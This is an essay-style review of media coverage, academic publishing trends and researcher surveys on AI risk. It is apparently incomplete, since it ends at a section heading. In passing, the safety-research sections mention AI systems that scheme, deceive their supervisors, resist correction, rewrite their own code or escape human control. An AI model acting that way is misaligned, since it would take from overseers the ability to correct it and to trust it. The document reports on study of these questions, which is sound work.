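*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed 30 years of the New York Times, measuring how much the newspaper discussed AI, how optimistic the discussion was, and which hopes and fears came up. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, and it increased sharply from 2009. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs grew in the last years studied, well before ChatGPT was released, but so did hopes for healthcare and education.

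Other studies of the period mostly agree, according to the literature review in Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. Among the exceptions, Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone grew gradually more negative through the 2010s. Several of the largest studies draw mainly on the same newspaper, the New York Times, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

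For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. The articles were cautious in tone and dealt more with present uses of AI than with speculation about its future. The number of articles about AI in these newspapers peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. ChatGPT was therefore released during a lull in coverage, at least in the elite American press, which makes the 2023 increase look a little steeper.

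### Six months either side of the launch

To study the news that most people see, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund started from a list of the world's most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that charge for access, including the New York Times. That left 18 sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), among them the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They then used Google to find articles about AI from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. After removing duplicates and false hits, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

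A program then tagged each sentence with the kinds of situation it describes. In a headline about why artists are warning against AI images, for example, it tags a warning, with the artists as the speaker. This is more informative than counting gloomy words because it distinguishes who is warning from what they are warning about. The researchers compared how common the danger-related tags were before and after the launch. Two researchers then read 400 of the sentences with those tags, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger or a remedy for it.

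| Measure | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger tags as a share of all tags | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (first reader) | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source (second reader) | 31% | 67.5% |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |
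| Sentences describing AI as thinking or speaking | 3.22% | 2.33% |

In their abstract, Ryazanov and colleagues report a tenfold rise in attention, but their own monthly averages show a rise of a little over sixfold. They acknowledge that Google may favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the increase.

Roughly four fifths of the increase in alarming articles came from growth in AI coverage overall. The figures imply about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share of AI articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month after the launch.

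The tone did change, though, with tags for warnings tripling as a share of the total. Both readers found that AI had become the source of danger in about two thirds of the danger sentences. Much of this danger came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one reader's count.

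There is less sign of a shift towards catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, came up in the same small share of AI articles before and after, and tags for catastrophes didn't become significantly more common. But the number of articles that mentioned AGI rose from 15 to 100, so people who read the news in general were more likely to come across it.

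Ryazanov and colleagues think the main trends are almost certainly due to ChatGPT. That is reasonable for the volume of coverage, but less so for the language of danger, because the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google happened in the same six months and could also have affected it. The extinction statement can hardly have affected the data, since it came out the day before they end.

The fall in human-like language is partly due to timing. In the summer of 2022, news sites ran many stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60, and these accounted for more than a fifth of the human-like sentences before the launch. The number of human-like sentences still rose, from 190 to 1,011, as journalists began to report what chatbots "said".

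### Anxious headlines

In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure fear more directly. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI over the same twelve months from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. About five times as many headlines appeared after the launch as before, which supports the lower estimate of the rise in attention. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones, but by a smaller margin than before.

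They also built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of each headline. Some features cover content, such as whether the headline mentions AI replacing people or escaping their control. Others cover style, such as whether AI is the subject of a verb normally used for people, whether the headline is in the future tense, and how few real people and places it names. They combined the nine statistically into one score from 0 to 10. After the launch, the average score rose by 10.6% overall, but it fell by 6.8% in the national papers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones.

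Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional papers rushed into a subject they had little experience of. The papers whose AI coverage grew fastest also tended to become more anxious, which gives this some support. But the 61% rise for the regional group is probably too high. Anxiety rose by between 16% and 59% at the four regional papers whose changes they discuss. Before the launch, many of the regional headlines came from La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers. Afterwards the Manchester Evening News, the most anxious, published 27 times as many headlines as before. This shift would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed its style.

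The index also reflects more than fear, because an easy-to-read headline phrased as a question to the reader scores higher even if it mentions no danger. Surprisingly, the average score began to decline in both groups of papers in March 2023, so that spring's wave of warnings brought more headlines about AI without making their tone more anxious on average.

### Where extinction ranks

On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched a large news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found just over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017. Only about 200 were in British newspapers, the first of them in 2007. The count understates coverage of extinction, because articles can discuss it without using the term, but it also includes articles that mention the idea in order to reject it. Even so, 2,000 articles in 18 years is very few for a subject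 that by then concerned heads of government.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023. A program rated the tone of 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative. Articles on regulation and security, about a sixth of the total, were less positive than those on the other main topics. They made up 35% of the coverage in Canada and 31% in Britain, while American outlets wrote most about business and Indian outlets about technology companies.

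The 6% figure makes press coverage look more positive than it was, because about an eighth of the articles came from two services that distribute company press releases. Tone is also a poor measure of alarm, since a sober report that hundreds of scientists fear extinction can easily count as neutral.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) avoided this problem by looking at which harms the articles described. The researchers gathered 31,252 articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise any negative effects of AI in them. GPT-4o found negative effects in 12,385 articles and sorted each harm into one of seven categories from a widely used list of AI risks. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300. The table shows the share of the 12,385 articles that mentioned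 each of the five most common kinds of harm. An article could mention several.

| Kind of harm | United States | Highest of the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Misuse by malicious people | 31.1% | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Unsafe, failing or limited AI systems | 20.0% | 21.4% (Israel) |
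| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.9% (Australia) |

Extinction falls under the category of unsafe, failing or limited systems, which appeared in no more than about a fifth of the articles about harm in any of the six countries. Extinction's own share must be lower, because the category also covers ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Journalists wrote far more about jobs, inequality, fraud and cyberattacks, which are also the dangers that most Americans rate highest in polls.

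When American right-wing outlets covered unsafe AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about AI that was unreliable or easy to manipulate. Right-wing outlets also gave more space to misuse and to discrimination, by which they often meant bias against conservatives. The sample includes only articles that were free to read, so it provides little evidence about newspapers behind a paywall.

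American news coverage of AI may also be unusually cautious. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares the stories that journalists tell about AI in different regions. It finds that North American news stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration, and warns against mistaking this for a global consensus. Americans are also among the most worried about AI in international polls, though journalists may be reflecting their readers' worry as much as causing it.

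### Who gets quoted

A small group of people has long supplied most of the expert comment on AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brennen and others of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media space given to such experts. Only 6% of the experts were women, and journalists favoured people in industry over those in universities. The group of reporters is also small, and Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman collected from four outlets over 11 years.

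The British press relied on an even shorter list of names for existential risk. In Nerlich's survey, Nick Bostrom appears from 2007, Martin Rees from 2012, and Elon Musk increasingly from 2015. Hinton joined them in 2023. They didn't all agree. In June 2023, Rees told *The Independent* that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not wipe out humanity.

After ChatGPT's launch, journalists quoted people more and wrote more about leaders, mostly executives and politicians. Tags for leaders rose by about 70% as a share of all tags in the data from the 18 news sites. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a sign that industry's dominance of the debate had worsened.

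Vicsek and colleagues found that coverage of an AI tool was more positive when the only people discussing it were its developers or sellers. Reliance on such sources may be one reason why the press was so favourable for so long. In the spring of 2023, however, several of the most quotable executives began to warn of human extinction, and journalists used to quoting them would have reported these warnings as readily as their earlier promises. Nobody has tested this directly.

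### Social media and television

People on social media seem to have been gloomier than journalists. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite the first Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, from 2023, which rated 42% of the coverage in digital news outlets as optimistic and 13% as pessimistic. On social media, 23% was optimistic and 31% pessimistic.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) contains the largest comparison of how newspapers and Twitter users discuss AI. The researchers analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter, now called X, up to April 2023. They used a program to group words that appear in similar contexts, then labelled each group. Products such as smart speakers took up a relatively larger share of the newspaper articles, while social and political issues took up a larger share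 of the Twitter posts.

Twitter users and newspapers both discussed existential risk, but in different ways. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic included "take over", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia", so hopes for AI and fears of it appeared together. In newspapers, the most similar topic was about campaigns, and its closest words included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". Some newspaper coverage that seems to be about runaway AI may therefore be about armed robots under human command. The Twitter data end before the extinction statement and come from verified accounts, which are a poor sample of ordinary users.

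The evidence on video is much thinner. In 2023 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted mentions of ChatGPT on American television. According to *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, stories became almost daily early that year, about two months after the launch. Business channels covered it most, led by CNBC. Among the cable news networks, CNN and Fox News gave it more time than MSNBC did, and Fox presenters also complained that the chatbot was "woke". The counts don't show how much of the coverage was about danger.

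The large counts by Allaham, Anthis and Vicsek and their colleagues all end in 2024, two years before staff at AI companies issued the latest warnings in September 2026.

### Whether coverage changed minds

Content analysis can show what journalists published, but not who read it or what they thought of it. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) is the best study that also followed readers. It examined whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger, and whether the news had driven it.

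The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023, and used a program to rate each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults several times. The main analysis began with 1,212 people and ended with 750. Panel members reported how many days a week they read each outlet, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how much positive and negative coverage each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey. The researchers could then check whether people who saw more negative coverage became more negative themselves, accounting for their views in the previous survey.

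News did teach people that ChatGPT existed. Awareness rose from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

But the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. Those who saw more negative articles were no more likely to think it would make society worse, and those who saw more positive ones were not significantly more hopeful. The estimates were all close to zero, with margins of error narrow enough to make a large effect unlikely. Dubèl and colleagues also found no moral panic in the press, where the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell during the year.

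This is good evidence against the simple idea that gloomy articles make their readers gloomy, but it has limits. The researchers inferred what people read from their usual habits, and such rough estimates tend to hide small effects. The sample was also not random. More importantly, the questions were about ChatGPT, and people can find a chatbot useful and still fear what later systems might do.

The method compares people who saw different coverage, so it can also miss the effect of a story so big that everyone hears about it, from friends or television if not from a newspaper. Heavy and light readers may then change their minds together. The survey averages may show such a change. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer fell from 3.58 in January and February to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, and was back at 3.54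 by July and August. The researchers report a slight trend towards more positive views, but their model compares each answer with the previous one, so that trend starts from the low point in spring. The dip could also have come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and were warier of it than those who already knew it.

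## The growth of academic writing on AI and its risks

Scholars began writing much more about AI several years before ChatGPT greatly increased news coverage of it. Bibliometrics, which studies a research field by counting its publications, citations and collaborations, can show when that growth occurred and in which disciplines. Like a count of news stories, it measures attention rather than opinion.

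### Social scientists and AI

In 1997 there were about 76 AI papers with social-science keywords for every 1,000 with technical ones, and by 2018 there were about 170. These figures come from *Comparing the Emergence of Technical and Social Sciences Research in Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of more than 550,000 records in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Most of the papers with social keywords had technical ones too, and few dealt with governance or ethics. The most common social keywords concerned economics and education.

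Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *evolution of AI*, looked at citations instead and concluded that the social and behavioural sciences were not keeping up with the volume of AI research. The two results are compatible if computer scientists wrote many of the papers with social keywords, which seems likely because technical keywords often appeared beside them.

Social scientists then began to write more about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Social Science* (Prieto-Gutierrez, Segado-Boj and França, 2023) found 19,408 documents from 2013 to 2022 in the social-science part of Scopus with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. The yearly number rose from about 1,000 in 2018 to about 5,000 in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so neither it nor the warnings of 2023 can explain the rise.

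*Sosyal Bilimlerde Yapay Zekâ Literatürünün Haritalanması* (Terlemez, 2026), a Turkish study, covers later years using Web of Science, a more selective database. In May 2025, Terlemez searched eleven subject categories, including sociology, law, education and religion, for English-language articles and reviews about AI or machine learning. Removing duplicates and incomplete records left 7,693 papers. Output grew by an average of 44% a year from 2015, doubling about every two years, and accelerated after 2020 and again after 2023.

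As a check, Terlemez ran a similar search in Scopus in March 2026 and found 66,810 papers, nearly nine times as many. Scopus covers more journals and has broader subject areas, and the later search also included papers from the last seven months of 2025. The number of social-science papers on AI therefore depends on the database and subjects chosen. Growth within one database is more informative, and in both databases it was far faster than in academic publishing generally. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), the yearly number of biomedical and clinical publications rose by 26% between 2019 and 2024, and the number in information and computer science rose by 72%.

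Much of this literature isn't about AI's effects on society. These searches would return both a paper that uses machine learning to forecast inflation and one that studies what AI does to wages. None of the three database studies separated the two kinds of paper, so the split is unknown, though keywords and citations give some indication. The largest groups of keywords that Prieto-Gutierrez and colleagues found centred on machine learning, covid-19 and big data, and a smaller group linked accountability with transparency. Of the ten most cited papers in Terlemez's collection, seven are about education, including six about ChatGPT or similar tools, and one is about the fairness of risk assessments in criminal justice. The most apocalyptic title, which asks whether generative AI means "Ragnarok or reformation", belongs to a paper about the future of teaching.

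Terlemez nonetheless concludes that the field has moved from studying AI as a technical tool towards studying its ethics, governance and social effects. The evidence is that the keywords that appear together in 2021–2025 differ from those in 2015–2020. This is a reasonable sign of a change in emphasis, but it doesn't show how many papers study AI's effects or how many of their authors are worried by what they find.

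### Safety overtakes ethics

The evidence is better in computing, where researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers the 69,290 papers that ten of these conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences are on machine learning or language processing, and three are on ethics and society. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

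They found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered the 1,213 ethics papers. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years, but the conferences themselves were growing quickly, so part of the rise would have happened even if researchers' interest in safety had not grown.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
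| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.49% | 6.36% | 13-fold |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3-fold |

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew about 38-fold, as their share of accepted papers grew 13-fold and the conferences grew 2.9-fold. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. Most of the increase therefore reflects a change in what researchers worked on. By contrast, alarming news articles multiplied after ChatGPT's launch mainly because there was more AI news of every kind. The number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled mainly because the conferences grew, while their share rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

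The growth of the conferences matters even more over a longer period. Five leading AI conferences published a combined 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Any topic that kept the same share of papers over that decade would have grown about tenfold, so reporting only the number of papers could make it look like a craze.

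#### How the definition changes the rise

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one that leading AI companies use in their safety policies. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Such systems were rare in 2020, so the definition biases the count towards recent years. A paper about tricking a chatbot counts as safety, but the same kind of paper about an image classifier counts as reliability research. Some researchers therefore entered the safety count when they moved from image classifiers to chatbots, without changing the kind of work they did.

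The 2020 count of safety papers is also very small, so if the model had missed just 17 that year, the true rise would be 25-fold instead of 38-fold. The labels seem fairly sound, since a second model agreed on 98% of the decisions about whether to keep a paper after the first pass. It agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper.

The rise is much more gradual under a broader definition. *Brainrot* (2026) gives about 600 safety papers at leading conferences in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. The share rose by a third in three years, from a much higher base than in Silva and Oduro's study. The two studies cover different conferences and years, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both show safety papers increasing faster than conference papers overall.

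The claim that safety passed ethics in 2025 also depends on the definition of safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. It counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics over roughly the same years. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety and found that their own method had put only 27% of them in that class. Most of the rest were in reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more about ethics, on 81% of the papers.

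### Who works with whom

Safety and ethics researchers mostly attend the same conferences. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at the seven general conferences. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. To measure this, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its mix of keywords and each author by their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together.

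In that network, 83% of the links joined people in the same camp. Linking papers by shared authors instead gave a figure of 71%. Only 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of links within a camp to 90%.

The division is real, but the 83% figure probably overstates it. Authors got their labels from their papers, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if they chose collaborators without regard to field. Just over half of the authors in the network had also written papers with keywords from both fields, which suggests that the subjects overlap more than the collaborations do. The data also lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and 2025 was the year in which safety research grew most.

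The two fields also describe harm differently. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Part of this gap arises because they didn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Their main question was whether safety researchers study harm to Black people. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named a Black community. They acknowledge that their definitions classify most research on social bias as ethics, so they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race. Only three described racial harm as a safety issue.

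#### Who writes about society

The mix of researchers who write about social questions in technical AI research has also changed. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference accepts them. They trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical or social concerns and ran it on the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They also inferred each author's discipline from that author's earlier publications.

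Teams of only computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of the sentences about social concerns in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share written by teams that also included social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26% to 4%. These mixed teams had become a smaller part of the field, but over the whole period 35% of their main research questions were about a social issue, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers.

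The overall share of social content rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend, so computer scientists seem to have taken over the subject more than they enlarged it. This weakens the case for treating growth in the literature as growing alarm. But the measure is broad, and counts sentences about medical imaging or hate speech as well as those about the dangers of AI. It also doesn't record whether the author is hopeful or afraid.

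These figures also do not show that social scientists are losing interest in AI. Social scientists publish mainly in their own journals, where Scopus and Web of Science counts show that they are writing far more about AI than before. Some of the researchers counted as computer scientists may actually be computational social scientists, whose publication records look technical.

### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

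Very little of the peer-reviewed literature is explicitly about human extinction or an AI beyond control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind this literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for publications that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or used phrases such as "rogue AI".

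The search returned 233 results, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. Removing 45 duplicates left 188. The three reviewers read the abstracts and kept 110 English-language papers that seemed to be mainly about existential risk. At least two reviewers then read each paper in full, using a shared list of questions, and rejected another 29, leaving 81. Even the 188 papers, from all years combined, are few compared with the roughly 5,000 social-science documents on AI from 2022 alone.

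Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparison with people and measure its progress by its success in games and tests. Bareis and colleagues object that success on a test does not establish general ability. Many authors also link the loss of control to machines gaining consciousness, self-awareness or a will of their own, usually without explaining how a program would acquire them. They can fairly be criticised for this, but the main argument about control does not depend on consciousness, since the machine in Nick Bostrom's example could turn the solar system into a calculator without being conscious.

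The reviewers found that authors very often treat the future as something they can calculate. One put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Others thought a particular kind of AI system could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look like measurements and turn their authors into "experts". Some papers also describe a sudden leap to superintelligence that would leave people little time to act.

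Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money, companies and politics on which AI development depends. Most describe the technology as though it advances by itself. Among the exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely, and another author compares an uncontrollable AI to the market economy, which already steers people in pursuit of a return on capital.

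Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritize. Their method is better suited to finding hidden assumptions than to weighing arguments. They looked for rhetoric, exaggeration and omissions, and they report most of their findings with phrases such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether 20 or 60 of the papers depend on machine consciousness. The finding about chips and money is firmer, because "almost none" leaves less room for interpretation.

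#### What two databases leave out

Bareis and colleagues used Scopus and Web of Science because they expected journals that meet those databases' standards to publish careful arguments. This choice excludes much of the writing that made the subject famous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a book, and other influential work first appeared as blog posts, forum discussions, preprints and reports from companies or nonprofits. An earlier review they cite noted that writing without peer review dominated the debate. Weak reasoning in the 81 papers is therefore good evidence about what journals accept, but it reveals little about the best case for existential risk.

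Bareis and colleagues admit that critical scholars "seem to publish elsewhere", so the near-absence of social and political analysis in their sample may partly reflect where they searched. The search terms narrow the sample further, because the search would miss a paper that tests whether a model deceives its supervisors but doesn't use terms like "existential risk" or "rogue AI". They searched in September 2024, so the sample includes no papers on the much more capable systems that companies have released since.

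### Whether more papers mean more worry

Most AI safety papers are about faults that engineers would want to fix even if AI could never threaten humanity. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs, followed by a lack of ways to monitor what a system is doing. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

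Their search was bound to find many papers of the first kind, because "robust" was one of the search terms, and they left out online forums and most preprints. But the narrower definition that Silva and Oduro used gives a similar picture. Three topics make up 72% of their safety papers:

- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 761 papers.
- Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong, accounts for 422.
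- Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people intend, accounts for 398.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling AI systems that might work against their users, about scheming and deception, or about testing for dangerous abilities and biological risks. More than a third of the safety abstracts don't describe any harm.

More than 28 of the papers may have come from people worried about catastrophe. Someone who fears losing control of AI has good reason to study interpretability, because people may need it to detect a deceptive machine, but may not mention that fear in the abstract. The conference papers also leave out much of the work that AI companies and nonprofits publish themselves. But treating all 1,282 safety papers from 2025 as expressions of alarm would be at least as bad a mistake as counting only the 28.

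Safety's share jumped from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024, soon after the open letters but also soon after chatbots gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to test, so the timing doesn't show why it grew. Silva and Oduro link the growth of red-teaming and alignment training to the spread of chat models. A paper would look much the same whether a researcher wrote it because the problems were interesting, because companies wanted solutions, or because Geoffrey Hinton's warning was frightening.

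Among the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, the share on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideally rational machine would reason and act, fell from 17.6% in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight). One might expect more of this theoretical work if fear of superintelligence had been the main cause of the growth in safety papers.

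## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Several teams have asked AI researchers what they expect to happen, and people on both sides of the argument about extinction cite the results. Those who are alarmed cite a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something about as bad. Those who think the alarm is overdone cite a 2024 survey in which about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both figures are accurate, but the two teams asked different questions. A researcher could easily give such an outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about another risk from AI.

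### The AI Impacts surveys

Nick Bostrom drew on an early survey of AI researchers in *Superintelligence*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in the field. It urged them to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, since the results would reflect the field only if nearly everyone answered. Every later team has faced the same problem, and none has come close to getting nearly everyone to answer.

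The best-known surveys are those led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. She ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not yet released the 2024 results when she published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her methods in October 2025. In 2022 her team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences the year before, and 738 of them (17%) replied. In 2023 the team added four venues and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. It offered each of them $50 and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Replies came from 2,778 people (15%).

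*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the three versions of its extinction question word for word. The basic version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the basic version. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

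All respondents also got a broader question, based on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

| Question | Answers, 2022 and 2023 | Median, 2022 and 2023 | Mean, 2022 and 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
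|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 149; 1,321 | 5%; 5% | 15.7%; 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from losing control of AI | 162; 661 | 10%; 10% | 20.5%; 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | not asked; 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming AI surpasses people at every task | 559; 2,704 | 5%; 5% | 14%; 9% | 38% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. On the broad question, one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. A writer can therefore use the same answers to report researchers' estimate of the chance of extinction as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

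The wording also affected the answers in a way that is hard to justify. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high in both years. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates. The broad question had the lowest mean in 2023, although it told people to assume very capable AI, which ought to make a disaster more likely. Perhaps having to assign some probability to good outcomes made people less pessimistic.

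Wording had a far larger effect on dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but not at every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much. Relying on the difference between 5% and 10% in answers from the same people would therefore be a mistake.

The respondents were also more hopeful than headlines about them suggested. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. More than half attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. They were split on speed, with 35% preferring slower progress and 38% faster. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority,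 up from 49% in 2016.

### What the critics said

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Some critics were uneasy about the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replied in her FAQ that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. She had also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. The funding is a good reason to check the survey closely, which anyone can do because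 the questions and anonymised data are public. The critics in the article don't identify a result that the funders distorted.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that for some, respondents had to assume machines would surpass humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The broad question does include that assumption, but the other three don't, and their mean answers were higher. Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Still, asking for a probability of extinction implies that the possibility is worth estimating.

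Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it. He complained that the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk. Grace concedes much of this. She warns in her papers that specialists often forecast badly, and she recommends treating the figures as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because people had often claimed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. The survey can't establish much more than that, because an answer of 5% given after a minute's thought is evidence of opinion in the field but very weak evidence about the danger.

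#### Who answered

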